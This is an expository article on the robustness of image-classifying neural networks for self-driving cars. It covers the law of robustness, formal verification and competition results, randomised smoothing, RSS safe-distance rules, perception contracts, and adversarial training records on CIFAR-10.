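The usual training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains about 1.2 million images. Each image has 150,528 values, so $nd$ is about 181 billion. The table shows what this implies for networks of different sizes, ignoring constants. Its last column assumes that the network scores an image $+1$ or $-1$ and switches labels at 0, that the image's values are about 0.5, and that the adversary spreads the change evenly.

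| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Largest change per value that this constant rules out as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (one per image) | 388 | 0.001 |
| 25 million | 85 | 0.006 |
| 1 billion | 13 | 0.04 |
| 181 billion | 1 | 0.5 |

The Lipschitz constant measures a network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. The network may be much flatter near real images, so a particular image may tolerate a larger change than the last column shows.

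Bubeck and Sellke made a rougher estimate for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced $d$ with an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller. Their estimate for the full collection of 14 million images was 10 to 100 billion parameters. Existing networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had between 100 million and a billion parameters, so the two wondered whether robust models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

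The answer depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They also cite a study that puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which with 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, and some of those networks were already that large. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. On MNIST, their range of 1 to 10 million parameters overlaps with the sizes at which another group's networks became robust in experiments, and is much closer to those sizes than the 10,000 or so parameters that counting equations would suggest. However, an estimate that spans a factor of ten or more is a weak test of the theorem.

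### What the law requires

The proof needs random errors in the labels. Without them, the labels might follow a simple smooth rule, such as whether the image is bright, which a network with very few parameters could fit. The law therefore applies to networks that memorise mistakes. If annotators mislabelled 2% of the pedestrians and training stops before the network learns those mistakes, the law sets no minimum network size. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping early had already improved robustness in experiments.

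The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of a limited number of groups that each satisfy it. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it. So do some curved surfaces of lower dimension, and the surface's dimension then replaces $d$. Nobody has verified isoperimetry for photographs. Wu, Huang and Zhang proved related laws that don't require it.

The law assumes that the parameters are not too large, because a single number with enough digits could encode a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this trick to build a three-layer network that violates the law. For two layers, Shmalo proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) that the weights need no limit if each neuron's response consists of straight pieces, as in the widely used ReLU neurons. Fitting $n$ training examples with $k$ neurons then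 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit takes roughly one neuron per training example.

Each ReLU neuron adds a crease to the network's output along a plane. Creases along different planes cannot cancel, because the other neurons are locally linear at a typical point on any one crease. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its gradient can therefore change by at most $2L$ across a crease. This limits how many different functions with that Lipschitz constant the network can represent, even if its weights are very large. The argument fails for neurons with smooth activation functions, and the general case remains open.

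Even when all its conditions hold, the law gives only a necessary size. It shows that a smooth fit needs many parameters, but not that a network with many parameters will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke's own example of a sufficiently large model shows how little size can guarantee. It stores all $n$ training images, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers including the labels, and surrounds each image with a smooth bump that has the height of its label:

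$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n g(\|x - x_i\|)\, y_i.$$

The function $g$ falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1. If the images are random points on the unit sphere, they are nearly always more than 1 apart, so each bump falls to 0 before it reaches any other stored image. The model fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, which makes it robust on its training images, and it uses about the smallest possible number of parameters. But a new random image is about 1.4 away from all the stored ones, so the model outputs 0 there, whatever the correct label is.

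The law also applies to a small network made by compressing a large smooth one, if the small network fits the labels equally well. Compression lowers the required Lipschitz constant by at most a factor logarithmic in the original network's size, so only an exponentially large original could make much difference.

### From smooth scores to sudden changes of label

A detector that outputs only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the boundary between the two labels. The score used to choose the label can have a finite constant, but that constant alone doesn't measure how robust the labels are, because dividing every score and the decision threshold by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any label.

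von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure distances in the space of inputs. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. The *class stability* $S(f)$ of a classifier $f$ is the average margin over all images. They prove that if a classifier's error on the training data is lower, by a fixed amount, than the best true error rate that any classifier in its family can achieve, then its class stability is at most of order

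$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

as long as $p$ is at least $n$. Here $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. The proof needs isoperimetry and some mild conditions on the shape of the boundary. With $p$ close to $n$, images scaled to a length of 1 lie on average only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary, and a class stability of order 1 requires $p$ to be about $nd$, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

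This version assumes a finite family of classifiers. A network stored on a computer satisfies this assumption because each parameter has limited precision. With 32 bits per parameter, the natural logarithm of the number of possible classifiers is at most about 22 times the number of parameters, and the bound holds with this value in place of $p$.

For infinite families, von Berg and his co-authors use a different measure, the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. They prove that this ratio is small unless the network is large. But the ratio is only a lower bound on class stability, so this part of the theory does not rule out a small network that has a low ratio and still keeps most images far from the boundary.

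A bound on the average margin shows that small networks must be fragile on typical images. But a large network with a high average margin may still be fragile on the images that matter most on a road, such as those showing a pedestrian at dusk.

They trained networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training labels. For each test image, they ran several attacks and recorded the smallest change that altered the label. Wider networks generally had higher class stability. On CIFAR-10, stability followed the same trend as test accuracy, while the usual measures based on the size of the weights did not. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and in networks with neurons that switch abruptly between two values.

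On MNIST, the eight-layer networks at first became less stable as they got wider. Von Berg and his co-authors suspected that training time was the cause, since the narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to fit it and the widest only two. When the researchers trained every network for seven passes, stability rose with width as expected. In another test, they used artificial data spread so widely that the isoperimetry condition became weak, and stability fell again for the widest networks. They regard that result as preliminary.

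These measurements fit the theory but hardly test its prediction about size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million, while the largest fully connected network had about 36 million parameters. Stability had already begun to level off below that size. The authors attribute this to the limited accuracy such networks can reach, since beyond some point a larger margin would mean misclassifying more images. The attacks also tend to overestimate margins, because an imperfect attack may miss a closer change. The exception is images whose classification no attack could change within the largest distance tried, because the authors recorded that distance as the margin.

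It is still unknown whether ordinary training will make a large enough network stable. Von Berg and his co-authors cite a result on smooth regression by Simone Bombari and colleagues, who found that enough parameters produce robustness in one simplified model of a trained network but not in another, where only the last layer learns. A company with a large detector would therefore have to check the detector's stability directly. Computing class stability exactly is intractable in the worst case, as is computing a Lipschitz constant, so in practice the company has to use bounds.

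## Proofs for one particular network or vehicle

An engineer may want to know whether some small change to one photograph could make one trained detector miss the pedestrian in it. This question is narrower than the ones that general theorems about classifiers address. A certificate answers it with a computed proof that a particular system keeps a property under every disturbance in a given set. The proof needs only a lower bound on the photograph's margin, not its exact value.

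### Intervals in, intervals out

Take a toy detector with one input $x$, the change in brightness of a patch of the image. We measure $x$ in units of the largest change the claim allows, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0, 2x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the score

$$y = 0.4 + h_1 - h_2$$

is positive. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is just $\max(0, x)$, so the true score lies between 0.4 and 1.4 and the pedestrian is never lost.

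Nobody can spot such a simplification in a real network, so a verifier, a program that searches for certificates, works through the layers in order. The simplest method propagates intervals. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, $h_1$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 1]$. The score must then lie between $0.4 + 0 - 1 = -0.6$ and $0.4 + 2 - 0 = 2.4$. Because this interval includes negative values, it does not prove that the label stays the same. The interval is too wide because its lower bound combines $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 1$, which no single value of $x$ produces.

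The looseness builds up from layer to layer. Suppose a layer turns two numbers $a$ and $b$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. A second layer of the same kind turns them back into $a$ and $b$, so numbers that start between −1 and 1 end there too. But the intervals grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every layer, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

Linear relaxation reduces this problem by bounding each neuron with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Terms in these formulas can cancel, and in the 20-layer example they give the exact range. A ReLU neuron has a bend, so the verifier has to enclose it. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

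$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the toy detector this gives $h_1 \ge 2\alpha x$ and $h_2 \le (x+1)/2$, and therefore

$$y \;\ge\; 0.4 + 2\alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} \;=\; -0.1 + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the score is at least −0.1. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound is −0.6, the same as with plain intervals. Modern verifiers therefore search for good slopes using the kind of gradient method that trains networks.

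The bound of −0.1 is still slightly too low to prove that the score is positive, so branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.4. If $x \ge 0$, both are exactly linear and the score is $0.4 + x$. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In a larger network, every neuron whose input could have either sign may need a split, and $k$ such neurons create up to $2^k$ cases. The verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive and splits the others further. If it finds an input that actually changes the label, that counterexample refutes the claim.

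### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

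α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when it settled 2,575 problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The problems changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress. The 2026 total also looks better than the state of the art for cameras, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some other networks.

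| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
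| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems exclude photographs that basic linear relaxation could certify, so these rows understate how often a certificate is possible.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table. The claims cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because their attention layers multiply signals by each other, and linear bounds fit a product less tightly than they fit a ReLU.

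Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result deserves caution because a program that always answered "proved" would also have got full marks. The proposers had removed photographs for which they could find counterexamples, and no tool found any for the rest. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest in the table to a driving task. Their weights are almost all +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy, and the best of them classifies about 96% of German signs correctly. No tool proved any robustness claim about them. But for a simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one of the detector's boxes would still find the object.

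The disturbances can be very small. In one benchmark, where three tools settled 99 of 100 problems, an indoor camera moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. A car at 20 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in half a millionth of a second.

Verifiers can cover much larger regions when a network has a few physical inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The ACAS Xu networks advise a pilot which way to turn, based on five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Some verification problems for these networks originally took days or never finished, but three tools settled all 186 in 2026 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN also settled 80 problems about a simulated drone with a neural controller, proving 68 claims that the feedback loop was stable in a given region and refuting 12.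 A second small network modeled the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network matches it.

### The price of a provable network

Engineers can make certificates easier to obtain by including the bounds in the training objective, which is called certified training. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained this way to the competition. One classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each value alters it. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly and has certificates for 35.5%.

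These results also depend on computing time. A wider version of the first network has a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's photographs, after 1,000 seconds each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network could therefore be robust on anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% of the photographs, and the narrower one on 66.0% to 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, it is not known which network is more robust.

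A verifier is software and may contain bugs. SoundnessBench, another part of the competition, includes false claims with counterexamples hidden where standard searches rarely find them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, received eight penalties there, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that other software can check.

A proof may also fail to hold in the car because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the car's computer rounds every result. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine but not on another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify that the actual code is free of faults. It tests eight general software verifiers on networks written in the programming language C, with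 up to 170,000 parameters.

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size or design, whereas bound propagation has to follow every operation inside the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

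Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then no change to the image with a straight-line length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed label. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

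The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an adversary moves the image in some direction, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and more of the copies may fall where the network is wrong. For a given $p$, the share of wrong copies rises fastest if the network is wrong everywhere beyond a flat plane perpendicular to that direction. A share $1-p$ of the copies starts beyond the plane, so the plane is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image. Half the copies are wrong only when the image reaches the plane.

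The guarantee covers every change shorter than $R$, including changes that no known attack would find. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the stable label may still be wrong. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1.16 is enough to turn one colour value from fully dark to fully bright, or to shift every value by 0.003, less than one brightness step. By comparison, the snow in the earlier Minneapolis example changed a million-pixel image by a length of 283.

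More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides detail, which lowers $p$. A distant pedestrian might cover 4 by 10 pixels and differ from the background by 0.1 in each of three colours. With $\sigma = 0.5$, even the best possible detector, given the pedestrian's exact position, would mislabel 14% of the noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of photographs against changes of length 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered photographs. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 44%.

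Smoothing is also slow because the share $p$ has to be estimated from samples. If the network labels all $n$ noisy copies correctly, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. Showing that $p$ is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies, all labeled correctly. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 copies per image, which raises the provable radius only from $2.33\sigma$ to about $3.8\sigma$. A car that certified ten frames a second this way would have to run its network a million times a second for each camera.

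### A safe following distance

Some proofs concern collisions, which matter more to passengers than labels do. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no such action, because a neighbouring car could always swerve into it. Mobileye concluded that a driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all. RSS instead specifies what road users may reasonably assume about one another, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care.

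The best-known rule concerns following another car. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may suddenly brake, at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at up to $a$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

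or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead, it comes to

$$d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m},$$

close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend.

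Comparing where the cars stop is enough to prove that they never touch on the way. The front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, so once the rear car is moving faster, it stays faster until it stops. Once the gap starts to shrink, it therefore keeps shrinking until the rear car stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Engineers can apply the rule without analysing the software that plans the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits, but must carry out a prescribed manoeuvre, the "proper response", when the distance is no longer safe. A neural network can therefore do the planning while a short, verifiable program monitors the gap and brakes if necessary.

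Under the theorem, no collision occurs if everyone follows the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof constrains all traffic participants, not just the car that uses RSS. Suppose the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops instantly. A rear car that follows at 40 m and brakes at the required minimum of 4 m/s² then hits it at about 51 km/h. Under RSS, the rear car would not be to blame, because the front car stopped faster than the rule allows for. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s², which the rule permits but does not require, it stops about 2.5 m short.

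The braking rates put into the formula matter as much as the formula itself. If the front car brakes on dry asphalt while the rear car is on a frozen bridge and can brake at only 1 m/s², the safe gap is 206 m. If both cars are on the ice with that same limit, the gap is 31 m, because the front car can't stop quickly either. A company that used one setting for every surface would need the 206 m gap, and other drivers would constantly move into it. Mobileye's paper requires any reading of the duty of care to allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

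The calculation also assumes that the car knows the gap and both speeds. If the perception system's error is at most 3 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the speed of the car ahead, the car can compensate by keeping a measured gap of about 46 m. Increasing this gap cannot compensate for a failure to detect the car ahead.

### A contract for the camera

To justify a margin like this, an engineer needs a trustworthy bound on the perception error. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues obtain one with a "perception contract". Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the idea with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

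The method splits the proof into a mathematical half and a statistical half. For every true state of the vehicle, such as its position in the lane, the contract specifies a set of readings that the network might return. The mathematical half shows that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every reading in that set, however the errors are arranged. This resembles the camera theorem of Dean and colleagues, but the bound comes from a fitted set instead of a slope around the training images. The statistical half uses recorded or simulated images to check that the network's readings fall within the set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove, for instance, that a car stays inside its lane. It adds that only data supports the claim that the real vision system matches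 the contract, because the system and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests the approach on two simulated aircraft, one with 6 state variables and the other with 12. One aircraft had to land on a runway, and the other, a drone, had to fly through a series of gates. A single contract for all conditions may be too loose to prove anything, so the paper's algorithm refines it using both the data and the safety requirement. The analysis produces a set of positions and environmental conditions in which the aircraft can land safely or the drone can pass its gates. It also found conditions that could break the guarantee, such as a low sun. An operator could use these results to decide when not to fly.

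Two benchmarks from the 2026 competition use a proof instead of statistics, but they replace the real camera with a neural image generator. In one, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator and the controller together form a network of about 203,000 parameters with four inputs: the sideways position, the heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Each claim is that the steering command stays within a given band around a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 claims and refuting one. An engineer can then analyse the aircraft as a linear system with a bounded error, which is the form the control theorems require.

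The other benchmark tests a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead from a picture. A second network generates the picture with the vehicle at a chosen distance, and the claim is that the estimate stays within a stated margin. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 claims, refuted 12 and left one open. The refutations may be due as much to the margins the designers chose as to the quality of the networks. A proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce.

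Checking the statistical half of a contract requires many images when violations have to be rare. By the same calculation as for smoothing, if 6,905 test images contain no violation, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one image in 1,000 violates the contract. At ten images a second, that allows a violation every 100 seconds. To show with the same confidence that violations occur less than once in 100 hours of driving, the engineer needs about 25 million images without a violation, or 690 hours of video. Both calculations assume that the images are independent, which successive video frames are not, and that they come from the conditions in which the car will drive.

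Newer work uses the bound while the vehicle is moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a controller that infers the set of states that fit its observations and acts on the riskiest one. If the network estimates that a car is 10 cm left of the lane's centre and may be wrong by 30 cm, the car could be anywhere from 40 cm left to 20 cm right. Near the left edge of the lane, the controller would steer as if the car were 40 cm left. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* also infers possible states from observations.

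### Who writes down the disturbance set

All of these methods are open to the objection that their proofs cover only a set of disturbances specified in advance. A car may encounter disturbances outside that set, such as snow on the lens or a stop sign on a shirt, and the proofs do not establish how often this will happen.

Defenders of these proofs reply that any claim of robustness rests on assumptions, and a proof at least makes them explicit. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS is meant to break safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions". After a crash, investigators can compare the recorded gap, speeds and braking with the rule to see which assumption failed, whereas they would have no such list of assumptions to check if the only evidence for a network's safety were that it drove well in testing.

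The strength of this reply depends on the assumption. A company can measure its own car's braking on a test track, and its fleet can record how hard other cars brake. It can check a perception contract afterwards by comparing the network's readings with more accurate measurements, but a moving car usually has no perfect measurements to compare them with. Boeing had tried the landing method in simulation and planned a flight test. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told Nautilus that most errors come from things engineers wrongly think they know.

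For pixel changes, the assumption is easy to check but has little to do with driving. A new street photograph is almost never within a distance of 1.16 of one the company has already certified. Certified accuracy is therefore a statistic about test photographs, and as with ordinary accuracy, a figure measured in Phoenix may not hold in Minneapolis. The car could certify each new image as it arrives, if it had the computing power, but the certificate could be valid even when the detector confidently mistakes a snow-covered pedestrian for a post.

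A proof that a detector recognises every pedestrian would need a specification, a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Engineers can write the rules for two aircraft or two cars in metres and seconds, but for recognising pedestrians the only substitute available for now is a collection of labelled examples. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls the statements that verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications".

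## Controlled experiments on trained networks

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing a trained network faces, such as the pixels, the source of the photographs or the opponent, and measure how far its performance drops. This proves less than a certificate does, but it works for networks of any size and for disturbances that nobody can describe mathematically.

### Training against the worst change

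The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a min-max problem. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $L$ for its loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes to an image $x$ with label $y$, training should solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

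The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by making an allowed change to the current network's input. The engineer then adjusts the network to make this maximum as small as possible. In practice, a program alters each training image to raise the loss, a training step lowers the loss on the altered images, and the program then attacks the updated network. If the loss were close to zero at the true inner maximum, no allowed change could fool the network on those images.

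Computing that maximum exactly is intractable for large networks, so Mądry and his co-authors approximated it by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeping the image within the allowed range. To check whether the approximation missed much worse changes, they restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it doesn't rule out a rare, isolated change that is far worse.

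"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which became the standard limit. One network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. Larger networks did better. Very small networks could learn with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they predicted the same class for every image. This fits the theorems that link robustness to network size.

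The choice of attack also mattered. Networks trained against large one-step changes resisted only those and failed against repeated small steps. On MNIST, a network trained for changes of up to 0.3 kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack at that size, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes became slightly larger. Adversarial training thus makes a network robust to roughly the set of disturbances $\mathcal{S}$ that the engineer chose.

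### The record on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every tested change of a given size. Before 2020, research groups chose their own attacks, and many defences looked robust only because the attacks were weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every network with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, and lowers a network's score when someone finds a stronger attack. Its successive CIFAR-10 records include the following.

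| Year | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy (changes up to 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the 2024 record. Its result was still the highest in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the record may have lasted partly because researchers have stopped submitting.

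Much of the improvement came from data. One group's 2020 entries include two networks of the same design. The one trained with additional images has a robust accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 57.1% for the other. Later record-setting networks used tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic photographs. These results agree with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

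MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network, gave a higher record of 75.28% when applied to the 2024 record holder. A stronger attack later cut that figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and again on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 42.25% with the addition and 42.66% without it. In all three cases, the addition seems to have made the network harder to attack with the standard tools without making it more robust.

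A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. How loose the bound is depends on the network. One older network on the leaderboard has been proven to classify at least 32.24% of the photographs correctly under every allowed change. Its measured robust accuracy is 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a percentage point. But this network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. No comparable proof exists for the record holder.

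### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and his co-authors wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved simply because the networks were too small. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic photographs of varying quality. Then they fitted formulas to the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic photographs, their main formula reduces to

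$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing shrinks $E$.

The formulas made useful predictions at moderate scale. They implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger training run then set the 73.71% record, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

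The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy when extended much further. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. These figures extrapolate over nearly nine orders of magnitude and assume that nobody invents a better training method. The 90% ceiling is much less certain than the conclusion that scaling up the 2024 method is impractical.

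To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered photographs that the record network got wrong. On average they got about 64% right, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people confidently or hesitantly chose the same wrong class as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal.

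Assuming people would classify all the other photographs correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling. This match is less striking than it looks because both the assumption and the test favor humans. The attack searched for changes that would fool the network rather than a person. There were also only three judges, all of whom worked on the project. Still, the invalid pictures are a defect of the test. Removing them raises the record network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for humans to 96.5%, which leaves a wide gap.

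The invalid pictures also weaken an argument that perfectly robust classifiers exist. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are several times farther apart than the usual attack can reach. But they measured only the distances between photographs in the dataset, and an attacker can create a new picture that people would label differently from the original.

Networks and people may differ in a more basic way. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about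 20. If the images a network confidently labels as cats fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets of confident images, although even the most robust were far from 20 dimensions. This correlation doesn't prove that higher dimension causes fragility. Adversarially trained networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real photographs, so a fixed 90% threshold is stricter for them than for ordinary networks, and this alone might shrink their sets.

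### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 networks from RobustBench. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the ten most robust networks average 93.65% accuracy and the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, so the robust networks make about 13 times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, where the standard robustness test allows changes half as large as on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 77.9% and 91.0%.

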